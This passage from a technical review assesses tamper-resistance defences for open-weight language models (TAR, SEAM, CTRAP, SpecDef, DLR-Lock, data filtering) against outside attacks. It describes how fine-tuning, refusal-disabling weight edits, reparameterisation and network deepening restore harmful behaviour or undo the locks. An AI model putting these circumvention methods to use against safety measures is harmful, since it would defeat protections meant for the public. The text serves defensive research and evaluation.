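Neither framework included SEAM or CTRAP, but other groups have tested them. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks on six defences, two of them self-destructive (SDD and CTRAP). Harmfulness rose in every attack, by between 0.02 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in several cases the model also lost general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that changes involving no training raised the share of harmful answers from a SEAM-protected Llama 3.1 8B from under 10% to between 73% and 96%.

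The table lists some of these results alongside the developers' own. Each cell gives the result for the protected model first, then the undefended one. The models, attacks and measures of harm differ between columns, so the useful comparison is within each cell.

| Defence | Developers' test | Test by others | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 35.2% and 70.5% on hazardous biology | 0.76 and 0.88, worst-case harmfulness | Hossain and colleagues |
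| SDD | 0% and 80% of answers rated most harmful | Within 0.04 of each other, average harmfulness | Hossain and colleagues |
| CTRAP | 4.0% and 25.1% of answers harmful | About 0.52 and 0.53, harmfulness on Llama 3.1 | Zloczower and colleagues |
| SEAM | 9.5 and 76.6 out of 100, harmfulness | 73.4% and 76.6% of answers harmful | Kuo and colleagues |

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the source of TAR's own figures, also reports that TAR lowered general accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. The developers and outside testers agree that TAR substantially reduces general performance, and disagree mainly about how much protection it gives. The one clear success in Zloczower and colleagues' tests was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model. VAA also reduced general performance, and the model started with a general score of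 0.43 instead of the usual 0.66.

CTRAP's result on Zephyr came closer to what its designers wanted. As harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, general ability fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This loss of about 13% exceeded Hossain and colleagues' limit, but the model could still do far more than repeat one word.

Editing the weights to disable refusals worked almost as well on models protected by SEAM as on ordinary ones, both in tests by SEAM's developers, Wang and colleagues, and in one comparison by Kuo and colleagues. Kuo and colleagues also measured general ability after such an edit and found that the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. However, that score comes from a single edited model, while the range of 73 to 96% counts a request as answered if any of many edited versions answered it. The two results therefore don't quite establish that one set of weights met both halves of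 the joint success condition.

The real conflict is over further training, in the last row of the table. Both groups trained SEAM models on data with a minority of harmful examples, but Wang and colleagues found strong protection while Kuo and colleagues found almost none. Wang and colleagues used an older model, Llama-2-7B, and trained it for much less time. They also averaged a classifier's scores, whereas Kuo and colleagues counted harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues give no general ability score after this attack in their comparison, so the model may have been damaged. But a judge rated most of its answers harmful, so it can't have collapsed into strings of common words.

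Defenders also choose how strong an attack to test against, and that choice alone can make a large difference to the results. Hossain and colleagues showed this by weakening one of their attacks and tuning two defences against the weaker version. One of them, Booster, then cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence got harmfulness below 0.82 on any model, so someone who had run only the weaker attack could have reported success in good faith.

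Outsiders can underestimate a defence by testing a poor copy of it. Feng and colleagues may have done this when they tested SEAM with its default settings. Hossain and colleagues' version of TAR lowered average harmfulness only from 0.760 to 0.717 on attacks taken from the TAR paper. Either their copy was weaker than the original or TAR was never much better by this measure.

One replication could settle most of this for SEAM, whose code is public. Its developers would supply protected versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that they consider well tuned, along with versions trained without the coupling term. A separate team would run a search like TamperBench's on these models and the unprotected originals, train for longer than either group has so far, and record harmfulness and general ability throughout. The limit on lost ability should be relative to the unprotected original, so that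 a defence can't pass by weakening the model before release.

If any resulting model were both harmful and capable, SEAM's coupling would have failed within that budget. If every harmful model had lost its ability, but the versions without the coupling term had kept theirs, the loss could be attributed to the coupling. The first outcome seems more likely, given Kuo and colleagues' result and how SDD fared in a similar search.

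### Mostly tests of willingness

Nearly all of these results concern whether a model will answer harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues state that they studied only defences based on refusal, not those that keep a model ignorant. Zloczower, Kuo and their colleagues also scored answers to general harmful questions, which an ordinary model needs little new knowledge to answer. Their results are strong evidence that an attacker can make a model willing to comply again without much loss of ability. They provide little evidence about how hard it would be to teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks, or what else the model would lose in the process.

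Hossain and colleagues' data contain a hint that hazardous knowledge is tied more closely to general knowledge than harmfulness is. They compared how much each score changed across 48 combinations of model and attack. Tampering that lowered general knowledge, measured with MMLU-Pro, tended to lower hazardous knowledge, measured with WMDP, and the correlation between the changes was between 0.46 and 0.69. Changes in harmfulness had a correlation of $-0.39$ with changes in MMLU-Pro, which the researchers describe as largely independent. However, both knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a model that forgets how to answer such questions would do worse on both. Also, none of the attacks was an attempt to teach a model a subject it lacked.

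MMLU-Pro may also be the wrong measure of ability for a biology model. It was uncorrelated with LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills such as designing protocols and reading figures. Passing or failing the 10% limit therefore may not show whether an attacker's model has kept the skills that weapons work needs.

Harmfulness scores have a similar weakness, because they combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.76 on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, so most of the difference came from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers. Scores also depend on the judge. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the released TAR model with a second automatic judge, its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41,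 compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That difference of 0.35 is a much larger benefit than the 0.12 difference in worst-case scores.

TamperTest and the TAR paper measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, mostly on models that already had that knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained would be better to test because they never learned it. Hossain and colleagues say their framework can also evaluate defences that rely on a model's ignorance. Running its search on the filtered models, with tests of practical biology in place of StrongREJECT, would show how much effort it takes to add a missing capability and whether the model keeps its other capabilities.

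## Whether a minimum cost of relearning can be proved

If someone makes a protected model harmful in 400 updates, the attack takes at most 400 updates, and the next attacker may need only 40. Tests can therefore lower the estimate of how many updates a defence withstands, but they can't establish a minimum. A developer who wants the capabilities to stay inseparable for a given number of updates needs a proof that no attacker in some broad class can succeed within that number.

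### Recovery time and certificates

The recovery time of a released model is the number of updates it takes to bring harmful loss down to the attacker's threshold. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ updates with training method $A$, then

$$T(\theta_0, A) = \min\{\, t : L_H(\theta_t) \le \tau_H \,\}$$

and $T$ is infinite if that never happens. This is a slightly simplified form of the definition that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use. A certificate is a number $B$, calculated from some property of the released model, for which

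$$B \le T(\theta_0, A) \quad \text{for every method } A \text{ in a stated class}$$

A certificate of 1 is trivial, because any model that isn't already harmful needs at least one update to become harmful. To cover the joint success condition, $T$ should count only attacks that also keep benign loss below $\tau_B$.

The number of updates doesn't measure what an attack costs in money. One update may cost more on a larger network, and the count leaves out any changes an attacker makes to the model before the first update.

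### One function, many sets of weights

A function-preserving reparameterisation changes a network's weights without changing its outputs, but it can change how fast the network learns. In the earlier example of a signal multiplied by 2 and then by 3, changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 left the product at 6. If the weights are $a$ and $b$, the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so a small step of plain gradient descent changes the product by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. That is 13 for the original weights and about 400 for the new ones. At the same learning rate, the second version initially learns about 31 times faster, although a step that suits the first version may overshoot in the second.

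The general rule takes three lines. Let $M$ be an invertible matrix for which the weights $M\theta$ always give the same loss as $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient at $M\theta$ is $M^{-\top}\nabla L(\theta)$. Taking a gradient step there and translating the result back into the original coordinates gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, P\, \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad P = M^{-1}M^{-\top}$$

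The matrix $P$ is called a preconditioner. Plain gradient descent on the rewritten model behaves like gradient descent on the original with some directions slowed down and others sped up. In the example, $P$ multiplies the first weight's learning rate by 0.01 and the second weight's by 100.

### What this does to a coupling

The same rule applies to the angle between harmful and benign gradients, on which coupling depends. The following calculation is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result. Take the harmful gradient $(1, 0)$ and the benign gradient $(-0.8, 0.6)$ from before, and suppose a reparameterisation stretches the second gradient coordinate tenfold. The harmful gradient stays at $(1, 0)$ and the benign one becomes $(-0.8, 6)$. Their cosine is now

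$$\frac{-0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 6^2}} \approx -0.13$$

No output has changed. Shrinking the coordinate tenfold has the opposite effect.

| Second gradient coordinate | Cosine | Slowdown for lowering both losses | Harmful rate with benign loss held level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched tenfold | −0.13 | 1.5 times | 0.99 |
| Unchanged | −0.80 | 3 times | 0.60 |
| Shrunk tenfold | −0.997 | 27 times | 0.07 |

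The rates are fractions of the fastest possible rate in the same coordinates. In all three rows, a plain harmful step still raises benign loss by 0.8 for every 1 that harmful loss falls, because the harmful gradient has no second component. Stretching therefore helps only an attacker who trains on both harmful and benign data, because a small movement along the stretched coordinate now reverses the rise in benign loss.

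A developer can just as easily shrink a coordinate, as in the last row, which produces a cosine of −0.997 without changing what the model can do. A strongly negative cosine is therefore poor evidence of protection unless it stays strongly negative after a change of coordinates. SEAM's training loss includes this cosine.

If the benign gradient is a negative multiple of the harmful one, multiplying both by $M^{-\top}$ leaves them exactly opposed for every invertible $M$. If the two gradients don't lie on one line, a suitable choice of $M$ can make the cosine between them any value strictly between −1 and 1.

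A real network allows only some of these matrices. Typical function-preserving changes multiply one whole block of weights and divide another to compensate, so an attacker can't use them to stretch individual coordinates. If the angle between the two gradients and the ratio of their lengths were the same in every block, rescaling blocks wouldn't change the overall cosine. A defender could aim for that, but some networks also allow changes that mix the weights within a block.

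### Removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Filtering and unlearning seem to offer a better basis for a certificate. If the released model contains no information about the dangerous subject, an attacker may need some minimum number of updates to add it.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues test this idea with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. For filtering, the two quantities are the model's weights and the excluded dataset. For unlearning, they are the correct answer to a question and the model's internal representation of that question.

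A function-preserving reparameterisation leaves both kinds of mutual information unchanged. A certificate calculated from mutual information alone must therefore give the same $B$ to every reparameterised version of the model, and $B$ can't exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest. The certificate would still be useful if even that version recovered slowly.

Rosati and colleagues rule this out with a model that has a single weight. The input $x$ is either −1 or 1, the correct answer equals $x$, and the model's output is $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for both inputs and reveals nothing about the answer. Since $x^2 = 1$, the loss is

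$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ax - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

The gradient at $a = 0$ is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero. Separate weights can perform a benign task, and the step doesn't change them, so the attacker meets both halves of the joint success condition after one update. A certificate based only on mutual information therefore can't guarantee that relearning takes more than one update.

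The model recovers so quickly because its input already supplies the feature it needs, and it only has to learn a number to multiply that feature by. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of a filtered biology model if ordinary biology supplies most of the features that weapons biology uses.

A second example has two weights and the output $abx$. With $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$, the output is always 0. From the first setting, gradient descent can learn the task in one step. From the second, it never moves because both gradients are zero, although a slight change to the weights by other means would let it start learning. Two models can thus have the same outputs and reveal the same information, but have recovery times of one step and infinity.

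Conversely, two models that keep all the information can take different times to recover. Suppose a model with one weight sees a single harmful example whose label is −1 or 1, along with many safe examples that pull the weight toward zero. Each update halves the weight's distance to its current target. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If ten safe examples follow it, the weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign gives the label in both cases, but the second model starts further from the label and needs three updates instead of two to bring the loss below 0.01.

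These constructions refute a universal guarantee, but they don't imply that large filtered models relearn in one step. Rosati and colleagues say that the result limits certification, not the usefulness of filtering or unlearning.

### The filtered models in new coordinates

To test whether coordinates matter in practice, Rosati and colleagues took two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, one with strict filtering and one without. They rescaled weights in the attention layers without changing any output, then trained each version on hazardous-biology questions for 293 updates. The figures below are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60%.

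| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original coordinates | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower coordinates | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original coordinates | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster coordinates | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions when it was trained in faster coordinates, and the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one when it was trained in slower coordinates. A difference in recovery time between two models is therefore weak evidence about what knowledge they contain, unless the tester has looked for fast coordinates for both.

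The data don't support the stronger claims in Rosati and colleagues' introduction, that the original tamper-resistance results are artifacts of parameterisation and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". On held-out questions, which test learning better than questions the model has trained on, the filtered model in faster coordinates was still six points behind the unfiltered model. The gap is uncertain because there were only 100 held-out questions and three runs, but it might have been wider if the researchers had also tried the unfiltered model in faster coordinates.

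The test is also narrow. It used plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues note that other update rules need their own analysis. The 1,273 questions appear to be the unmodified WMDP set, in which some answers can be guessed from the options, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with biology. The test's 293 updates on exam questions are also a very different attack from the original study's 10,000 steps on biology text.

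Changing coordinates had a much larger effect in BERT-Tiny, a small language model. After the researchers trained it to forget two categories of news, it took 280 updates to relearn them in the original coordinates and 25 in new ones. The model's outputs and internal representations were the same at the start in both sets of coordinates, so differences in information can't explain the gap. This result comes from a single run.

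### Slowing learning through curvature

If information can't guarantee slow learning, a developer could try to control the speed of learning directly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, published eight months earlier, Rosati and colleagues did this by increasing the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds about $2/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the Hessian, so raising $\sigma$ forces an attacker to take smaller steps.

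The paper proves that inflating the largest singular value of a single weight matrix can raise the curvature of the whole network. In simplified form,

$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2 L) \ge \sigma_1(W) \cdot c$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix and $c$ depends on the surrounding layers and how well their directions line up with those of $W$. The method, SpecDef, inflates a few matrices and adds layers that cancel the change, so it too is a function-preserving reparameterisation. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

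Rosati and colleagues first tested SpecDef against ordinary training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had undergone unlearning regained 60% accuracy on hazardous biology in 26 to 120 updates. Every training run with SpecDef at a high enough setting broke the model instead, at every learning rate they tried. Weaker settings sometimes made learning faster.

In the same paper's comparison of earlier defences, nine methods applied after training lasted between 20 and 66 updates on average before accuracy passed 60% at the highest learning rate tested. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model lasted about 126. It was a different model from the others, and nobody searched for its fastest coordinates, but the result is some further evidence that filtering has an effect.

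What the paper proves about learning speed is weaker than it first appears. The bound on curvature is a true minimum, but the step from curvature to time relies on classical results such as

$$k \ge \frac{\sigma^2 \,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\theta_*$ is the destination and $\sigma$ now stands for a limit on curvature everywhere. This gives a number of steps $k$ that is *enough* to bring the gradient's length below $\epsilon$. Learning may finish much sooner. Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection to defences based on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest.

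The earlier two-weight loss, $50x^2 + 0.005y^2$, shows how large the gap can be. Its second derivatives are 100 and 0.01, so the condition number $\kappa$ is 10,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, halving $y$ takes about 6,900 steps, but one step takes $x$ to exactly zero. If training starts from $x = y = 0.1$, that step removes 99.99% of the loss. An attacker who only has to get below a threshold would already have finished, despite the high condition number.

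Nguyen and colleagues prove lower bounds on the remaining loss. Roughly, loss stays high if $\kappa$ is large and the harmful gradient stays small along the whole path, which they call a plateau. Their proof covers only plain gradient descent and assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, with curvature between two positive limits everywhere, which isn't true of large neural networks. The bound also depends on the size of the gradient at every later step, which a developer can influence at release but can't set in advance.

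*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* proves that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can weaken it by making the network deeper. Under standard assumptions about a network's inputs and activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. If their largest singular value is $S$, the attacker can build an equivalent network, up to $k$ times as deep, whose largest singular value is only $S^{1/k}$. If $S$ is a million, for example, tripling the depth reduces it to 100. The attacker's work grows in proportion to $k$, while the defender has to raise $S$ exponentially in $k$ to keep pace.

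In a test on a small model, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many parameters at one strength and ten times as many at 100 times that strength. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An attacker may not need the larger network, because SpecDef's added layers can merge back into the ones they compensate for, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge.

### Models that are cheap to run and expensive to train

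Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, argue that locks based on reparameterisation, which change a network's coordinates, are easy to reverse because the original coordinates, or equally good ones, are easy to compute. They also doubt that a defender can find a better lock by gradient training, since the defender would be using optimisation to find weights where optimisation fails. In a small digit-recognition network, gradient descent couldn't find weights that were much sharper or much further away and still computed the same function, although simple rescaling produces such weights. That experiment didn't test coupling, but SEAM also relies on gradient training to obstruct gradient training.

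Sakamoto and colleagues' own lock, DLR-Lock, changes the network's architecture by replacing each MLP block with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers, trained to imitate the block. The parameter count stays about the same, but the number of intermediate results grows with the length of the chain. Running a model requires only a forward pass, so the computer can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. Training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, so the computer has to store those results or calculate them again.

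They define the strength of a lock as the factor by which it increases the fewest hours of computing an attacker needs to reach a given performance by any available method. This measure is closer to what a developer cares about than a count of updates, and it includes time the attacker spends searching for good settings.

In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the lock reduced MMLU accuracy from 40.3% to 36.8%, a relative loss of about 9%, but did not affect prediction of ordinary web text. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss when fine-tuned. Reaching the locked model's own best loss took 4.8 times as much text as it did for the unlocked model, and each token took a third more computation, so fine-tuning required at least 6.4 times as much computation overall. The measured ratio was 109, but much of that came from unoptimised code that a determined attacker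 could speed up.

The factor of 6.4 was measured for the attacks tried in the paper and is not a proven minimum. The paper's proof gives a cost that grows in proportion to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the network and $r$ the width of the thin layers. The proof covers only an attacker who stores every intermediate result. It doesn't cover one who recalculates them, which is the obvious countermeasure and the one used in the experiments. It also assumes that the locked model needs at least as much training text as the original.

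An attacker can also turn the thin chains back into ordinary blocks. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as locking the model did, and may need text similar to the original training data. That could deter someone with a small budget who wants the model for one task. But an attacker has to do this only once, and anyone can then download the unlocked copy.

### Slowing harmful training alone

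Both locks hinder good uses as well as bad ones. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an early workshop version of SpecDef, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues describe the method as locking training "globally", on any task. DLR-Lock likewise raises the cost of fine-tuning in every domain. A laboratory that wants to adapt a biology model to its own vaccine data faces the same obstacle as someone building a weapon, and has less reason to pay to get around it. Sakamoto and colleagues present this as a trade-off, because it also means that an attacker can't avoid the cost by choosing different harmful data.

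Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study when selective slowing is possible. They consider a linear network whose first layer, with weights $\theta$, the developer trains and releases. The attacker keeps that layer fixed and trains a new output layer on top. With squared error, the Hessian for the attacker's task is

$$\theta^{\top} K_H\, \theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^{\top} X_H$$

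where the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful inputs. The benign task has the same form with its own inputs. Zheng and colleagues call the model immunised if $\theta$ makes the condition number much larger for the harmful task, makes it no larger for the benign one, and preserves benign performance.

Whether a developer can do this depends on the directions in which the two sets of inputs vary most. If those directions line up perfectly, in the same order, no $\theta$ can both maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the benign one. If $K_H$ equals its benign counterpart, the two condition numbers are always identical. The labels don't appear in the formula, so in this model two groups who ask the same questions for different purposes will learn at the same speed.

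Zheng and colleagues report that their method also worked on non-linear image networks, which the theory does not cover. Nguyen and colleagues apply a related method to language models, promoting plateaus only on harmful data, and report that benign training still largely works. Both methods need the network to represent differences between harmful and benign data. Because vaccine and weapons biology overlap so much, selective slowing is likely to be hardest there, where developers most want it.
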